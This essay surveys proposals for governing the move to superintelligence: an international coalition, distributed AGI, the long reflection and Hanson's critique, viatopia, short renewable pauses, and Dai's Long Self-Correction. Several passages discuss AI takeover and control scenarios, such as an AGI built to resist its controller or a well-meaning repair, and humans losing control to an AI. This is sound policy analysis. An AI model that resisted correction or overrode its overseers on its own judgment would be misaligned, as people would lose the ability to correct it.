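MacAskill prefers a coalition to a single state because he thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence. If even five countries shared control, they would be unlikely to all become authoritarian. The members would also have to agree on the rules their shared AI follows, and none of them would want it to help a leader overthrow democracy in another member state, so a coup would be less likely in every country.

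Suppose each of the five states has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others. There is a 67% chance that at least one does, but only about a 6% chance that at least three do, and a 0.03% chance that all five do. A coalition that decides by majority is thus much safer than a single state. The advantage would shrink if the same crisis, or the same flaw in their shared AI, threatened democracy in all five.

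It would also shrink if one member made most of the decisions. According to Forethought, other countries could get most of the benefits of an international project by having meaningful influence over only a few decisions, while the United States made the rest. This makes the plan easier for the United States to accept. But if the American government became authoritarian, the other members could restrain it only on decisions where they had a real say. They would most need a say over whom the AI obeys, who can retrain it, and whether it may help with a coup.

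Bob, who is outside the coalition, may find the coalition even more threatening than a single state, because it is stronger and fewer powerful countries are left to help him resist it. Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, and making the coalition's arrangements explicitly interim. The benefits might persuade a small country that never expected to win the race. China might still want to sabotage the project before the project became too strong, unless China could check the promises.

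MacAskill is fairly sure that a coalition would be better than an American government project, but much less sure that it would be better than leaving development to regulated private companies. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, and hesitates mainly because it would be so unusual. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues more confidently for working out a detailed plan now, in case some event suddenly makes governments willing to adopt one.

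The best case for the coalition assumes that its members stay democratic for mostly independent reasons, that the smaller members have real power over the most dangerous decisions, and that outsiders gain more from cooperation than from sabotage.

### Many holders

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is wary of putting so much power in one place. He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, an approach he calls "defensive acceleration". If defence becomes easy enough, nobody has to trust a world government to use its power well. A society that makes a terrible moral mistake won't impose it on everybody else, and people who disagree with the majority can keep their ideas alive somewhere.

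One of Herd's readers imagined a hundred AGIs, most controlled by governments and a few by companies or rich individuals. Ideally, none would have more than 20% of the total power. Any one of them might be able to destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it and prevent anyone from building an AGI that would try.

Herd's reply is that the other 99 may not know whom to punish. An attacker could build its weapons underground or in space, or make an attack look like the work of somebody else's AI. Two rivals might then destroy each other while the real attacker watched. The 99 could try to prevent this by monitoring everyone's technology, but then they would need a strong central authority of their own. (Some people hope that encryption could let AI systems do the monitoring without revealing anyone's private affairs. Herd doesn't know whether that is possible.)

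Buterin's concern nevertheless changed Herd's mind about centralised power. Herd had dismissed the risk, partly because an AI smarter than humans seemed unlikely to stay under anyone's control. But obedient AI makes a permanent dictatorship possible, and the people who fight hardest for power tend to get it. Herd would now like an international consortium to control AGI, perhaps under people chosen for their good character as well as their intelligence, but doesn't expect governments to create one in time.

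MacAskill's biggest worry about widely distributed power is extortion, since no higher authority could stop it. He thinks people still need to design a system that rewards trade without rewarding threats.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes an alternative to a national "Manhattan Project" or an international body modelled on CERN or Intelsat. Private companies would develop AGI, and people around the world could invest in them. That would spread the profits and give outsiders less reason to resent the winner, but it wouldn't necessarily spread control, since a small shareholder has little say over what a company's AI does.

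Spreading AGI among many holders is safest if defence is easier than attack, victims can quickly identify an attacker, and each holder can survive long enough for the others to help. If those conditions don't hold, spreading it would be a mistake that is hard to reverse, because someone would have to take AGI away from holders who could fight back. Giving one state control is also hard to reverse, because the state could refuse to give it up. A coalition could probably change the arrangement more easily, by admitting new members or dissolving itself, provided no member had secretly gained control of the AI.

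## Is open-ended reflection the right goal?

Treaties, coalitions and dominant powers are all ways to keep people waiting long enough. Some critics think a long wait would be a mistake even if it were possible. Others share the aim but want a plan that depends less on a long truce.

### Hanson's attack on the long reflection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that people's small choices influence each other and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Nobody decided to rebuild most of the world's cities around cars, for example, but undoing it now would cost a fortune. To avoid irreversible change during a reflection, somebody would have to prevent such changes for centuries. That takes far more control over everyday life than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks any body with that much control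 would deserve the name "world government".

He also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to think it was the proper way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could keep it going forever.

Suppose 100 groups must all agree to end a period of reflection, and each independently has a 95% chance of being willing. The chance that they all agree is about 0.6%. If only two thirds had to agree, they would almost certainly end it. But a lower threshold also lets a majority act on its values too soon. A body strong enough to stop anyone from ending the reflection early may also be able to keep it from ever ending.

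Hanson draws on an earlier critique, Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Stocker expected that many people would have to give up short-term gains, and that only authoritarian institutions could make them do so. He also asked why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

Ord thinks Hanson is attacking a straw man. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 essay by Dai, Ord wrote that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning every new technology or choice until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. People could take such a step once they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer way to do it.

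Everything else would continue, including the messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that Ord credits with dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years. He is wary of formally structuring the process because that could make it more likely to get stuck. He was similarly cautious in a passage from *The Precipice* quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Ord wanted only the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, and he warned that a world with a single point of control might end in global totalitarianism.

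This is a good answer to the objection that a reflection would have to police everyday life. Hanson himself concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But ordinary change can also damage deliberation, as Dai thinks social media has done, and Ord's rules wouldn't stop it. Ord expects such problems to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less confident, and thinks humanity might go wrong early in the process or end it because of collective overconfidence.

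The length of the reflection is a bigger problem. Ord pictured it happening before superintelligence, with the help of safer tools such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. No controller would have an overwhelmingly powerful AI to misuse. But everyone who could build one would have to refrain, ideally for thousands of years. With five such actors, each with a 0.5% chance per year of building one, the chance that all five refrain for even 1,000 years is practically zero. The yearly risk would have to fall steeply, and Hanson would ask what sort of government had reduced it.

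Some of Hanson's critics would accept even endless reflection, because they think extinction or a future without anything people now value would be worse.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia, his term for a society on track for a near-best future. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares the idea to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they know where they should go. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, which are useful whatever future their members hope for:

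- plenty of material wealth
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that destroy more than anyone wins
- trade that leaves all sides better off
- a very small chance of catastrophe

A society also has to be able to choose its direction. MacAskill's provisional conditions for this include keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. The society's ways of making decisions should help people get what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn.

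MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If it scores 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing of value scores 60 and qualifies. A society with a 70% chance of reaching it and a 30% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good (−100) scores only 40, so it doesn't qualify.

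So a viatopia can be quite dangerous. MacAskill thinks it can also be brief, because superintelligence might do a great deal of thinking in little calendar time. He estimates that the actual world, even if humanity survives, is on course for only 5–10% of what the future could be, which is far below the threshold.

Viatopia doesn't solve the instability problem, because two items on MacAskill's lists, avoiding war and building arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, assume a solution. Rival controllers would find both hard. The lists are more useful for setting priorities. MacAskill worries that a government that only tackles the most urgent problem each time might pursue quick benefits, such as faster cures, when it should be investing in wisdom and security.

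On the ethical side, he has to assume that people with very different values need much the same things along the way. David Mathers, a commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. One answer is that people agree far more that peace and knowledge are useful than on what these should ultimately be used for. Mathers also noticed that the lists don't mention concentration of power. This omission is serious because a dictatorship could have all five primary goods.

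Dai objected to arranging debate so that better arguments win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone eventually accepted it.

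Another commenter suggested leaving the steering to markets, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harmful side effects. Ord replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Billions of people could still live in poverty under that guarantee, so a good outcome would depend mostly on redistribution, which is a political choice.

### Extending a short pause

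MacAskill's most concrete suggestion is to begin with a pause short enough that governments might agree to it. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* presents this as the good counterpart of lock-in escape velocity. The leading country would pause frontier AI development for a month, perhaps on its own. By the end, its leaders may see that they need another month, and later several more. They would make each decision with better information and AI advice than the last.

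The same could work for a constitution. Once somebody has built aligned human-level AI, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to a convention. They would have one month to decide questions such as who owns the resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month wasn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

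This assumes much less about politics than a centuries-long pause, because nobody has to promise to wait for centuries. But the waiting can now fail at every renewal, so the extensions have to get longer. Suppose the delegates have a 90% chance of agreeing to each extension. If the first period is a month and each later period is twice as long as the one before, they need only ten extensions to cover a century, and have about a 35% chance of agreeing to all ten. If every extension is for one month, they need 1,199, and even a 99.9% chance of agreeing to each one gives only a 30% chance of lasting the century.

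A commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* pointed out that adopting a constitution for a month, then a year, then longer, is itself a gradual slide into lock-in. The same commenter questioned the comparison with escape velocity, because a government that is entrenching itself wants the same thing at every step, while the delegates' motives may change as they deliberate. Another commenter warned that people who want faster progress will see a one-month pause as the start of a very long one, and may therefore oppose it.

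The leader would also need its rivals to join fairly soon. On Amodei's estimate of the American lead, China would catch up within a year if the US halted completely and China kept going at full speed.

### Obedience as a stepping stone

Herd would shorten the dangerous period in another way, by using obedient AI only until it can help build an AI with good values of its own.

Obedience is a safer first target because it lets people correct mistakes. Suppose an early AGI decides to cure cancer by eliminating people, but isn't yet powerful enough to do it. If it follows instructions, its controller can ask about the plan and tell it to stop. Later, when the AGI is much more intelligent than people, the controller tells it to solve the harder problem of giving an AI good values. Humans then hand over control, so that no future tyrant can get hold of an obedient superintelligence.

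How worthwhile the handover is depends on how long people would otherwise have to wait. With the usual five controllers, a truce has about an 88% chance of lasting through five years of preparation and an 8% chance of lasting a century. If a completed reflection would always find the right values, the handover is better than a century of waiting if it has more than a 9% chance of going well, but it would need about an 88% chance to match a ten-year reflection.

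Herd would accept an AI aligned with anything close to common human preferences, at least for now. Perfection seems impossible anyway, because people's values depend on the path by which they develop. Most people might think the resulting world was thousands of times better than anything before it. Someone who agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse will worry that even such a world could fall far short of what was possible, and that the handover would make the shortfall permanent.

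The plan also needs controllers who are willing to give up the greatest power anyone has ever had. Until they do, they must stop AGI from spreading, and Herd accepts that this will probably require a ban on open-source AI at some point. The technical problem is hardest at the handover, because from then on nobody can tell the AI to stop, and having that ability was what made obedience attractive.

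A more cautious controller could limit the new AI to preventing attacks and protecting people's freedom, leaving people to argue about everything else. That would lock in fewer values, but it would also be much like the world government Hanson fears, with a machine in charge.

### AI that can refuse its controller

Other critics would rather not build obedient AGI at all, even temporarily. They use Bostrom's distinction between a *transition risk*, which people face while moving from one situation to another, and a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the situation does. AI that accidentally pursues the wrong goals is mainly a transition risk, since the danger falls to nearly zero once engineers know how to prevent it. Obedient AI is mainly a state risk, because somebody could abuse it for as long as it exists. The first controllers may be kind, but power can corrupt them, and their successors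 may not be kind.

Abuse of AGI could lead to war or lasting dictatorship. It could also lead to humans losing control of the AGI, if a dictator gave it more and more freedom to deal with enemies. Laws about who may use the AGI would offer little protection, because an obedient AGI wouldn't resist a leader who ignored them.

The alternative is an AGI that serves people in general rather than any particular person. It would be more like a university with academic freedom or a constitutional court than a tool. Over generations, it would respect human rights, help meet people's needs, and resist anyone who tried to take it over. It would need some goals of its own to do this, and might develop strange ones, such as a preference for a certain kind of art. People would accept these goals in exchange for what the AGI does for them.

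Herd's order, which puts obedient AI first, makes sense if the main danger is an AI with the wrong goals, because people can correct an obedient AI. It is a bad choice if the main danger is abuse, since copies may spread quickly and the people who control them will have strong reasons to keep them. But engineers who skip the obedient stage have to get the AI's independence right without much chance to correct it, because an AI that resists a tyrant's changes may also resist a well-meaning repair.

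The plan treats democracy and human rights as good enough to build in now, so it would settle some questions before any reflection. If the plan's AGI always upholds democratic rights, countries that reject those rights will build their own AGI, which may obey whoever controls it. If the plan's AGI is flexible enough for those countries to use, it will protect rights less well at home. One suggested solution is for democracies to develop AGI faster than their rivals and then share the economic benefits only with countries that adopt democratic norms, but this would give those rivals a strong motive for a preventive attack. The plan's originator now thinks AGI development may have to slow down radically for things to go well.

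A related proposal would align AI with a whole society's values, as determined by democratic institutions under human control. Engineers would regularly update the AI as those values changed. Supporters want to work out how to do this before intent alignment is solved, because people who already had obedient AI would try to block anything that took away their power.

The updates would leave more room for reflection than a fixed set of values, but a society doesn't always have one view to build in. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The result depends on the voting rule, so whoever sets the rule gains power over the AI. Controllers who would have fought over the AI may fight over the elections, the courts or the update process instead.

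A less drastic option is an AI that obeys its controller except in a few extreme cases. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill named how an AI should behave in a constitutional crisis as one of the high-stakes questions about its character. An AI that refused only orders to help with a coup would keep most of the room for correction that Herd considers valuable. Somebody would still have to define a coup in advance, and the AI would have to recognise one when its controller denied it.

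### Slowing down until people are wiser

Dai thinks it is over-optimistic to expect that AI will be safe as long as it is obedient, it is aligned with a favourite moral theory, or the right people win the AI race. He believes humans are too flawed to build very powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. He therefore proposes a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity holds off building extremely powerful technologies while it tries to fix those flaws.

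He distinguishes this from a long reflection, which seems to him to imply that people mainly need more time to think. His list of flaws suggests that they need more than that:

- Every major moral theory has serious problems.
- People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are.
- Much of morality is a competition for status that discourages careful thought, and people rarely discuss how strongly they want power and status.
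- Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding philosophy can easily lead people astray.

Dai thinks these problems would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced human intelligence. He is hopeful mainly because humans have somehow made progress on them over a very long time. That progress may continue if nobody gets the power to derail it permanently. In another thread, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that addressing some dangers of AI other than a takeover probably requires a long pause, perhaps several decades.

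Ord found little to disagree with. He sees the correction as part of the long reflection, although he isn't sure what it would mean for humans to be bad at philosophy. He and Dai differ more about the order. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then think things through. Dai doubts that humanity can be safe until the correction is mostly finished, because people with these flaws could ruin the process themselves.

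One of Dai's readers asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. Dai offers no test, which makes it hard to answer Hanson's worry that the waiting would never end. Another reader doubted that moral progress is so mysterious, arguing that machines made it easier for rich people to live without slaves and that modern media punish public figures who behave badly. If technology drove much of the progress, slowing technology might slow the progress too. But Dai wants to hold back only the most powerful technologies, so this objection matters mainly if the next moral progress depends on those.

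Another objection is that the conclusions of any kind of reflection may depend on accidents, such as the order in which people read history and philosophy, so two versions of the same process could end in fierce disagreement. A reader who raised this objection suggested that humanity shouldn't pursue any set of values to the limit, and should begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. This would reduce the damage if the reflection went wrong, but it would also give up much of what a correct answer could offer.

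Slowing AI development leaves the problem of rivalry in place but moves it to a time before anyone has superintelligence. If five actors could each break a pause, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any given year, the pause has about a 47% chance of lasting 30 years. With 20 such actors, the chance is about 5%. The number of actors could well grow, because better algorithms let people build powerful AI with fewer chips.

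A pause before superintelligence has one important advantage over a truce between controllers who already have it. Anyone who breaks the pause still has to build the AI, which may take months or years, giving the others time to respond. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because they would be looking for large training runs. But the frontier training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and Dai is asking for decades. He accepts that the correction might fail even with enough time.
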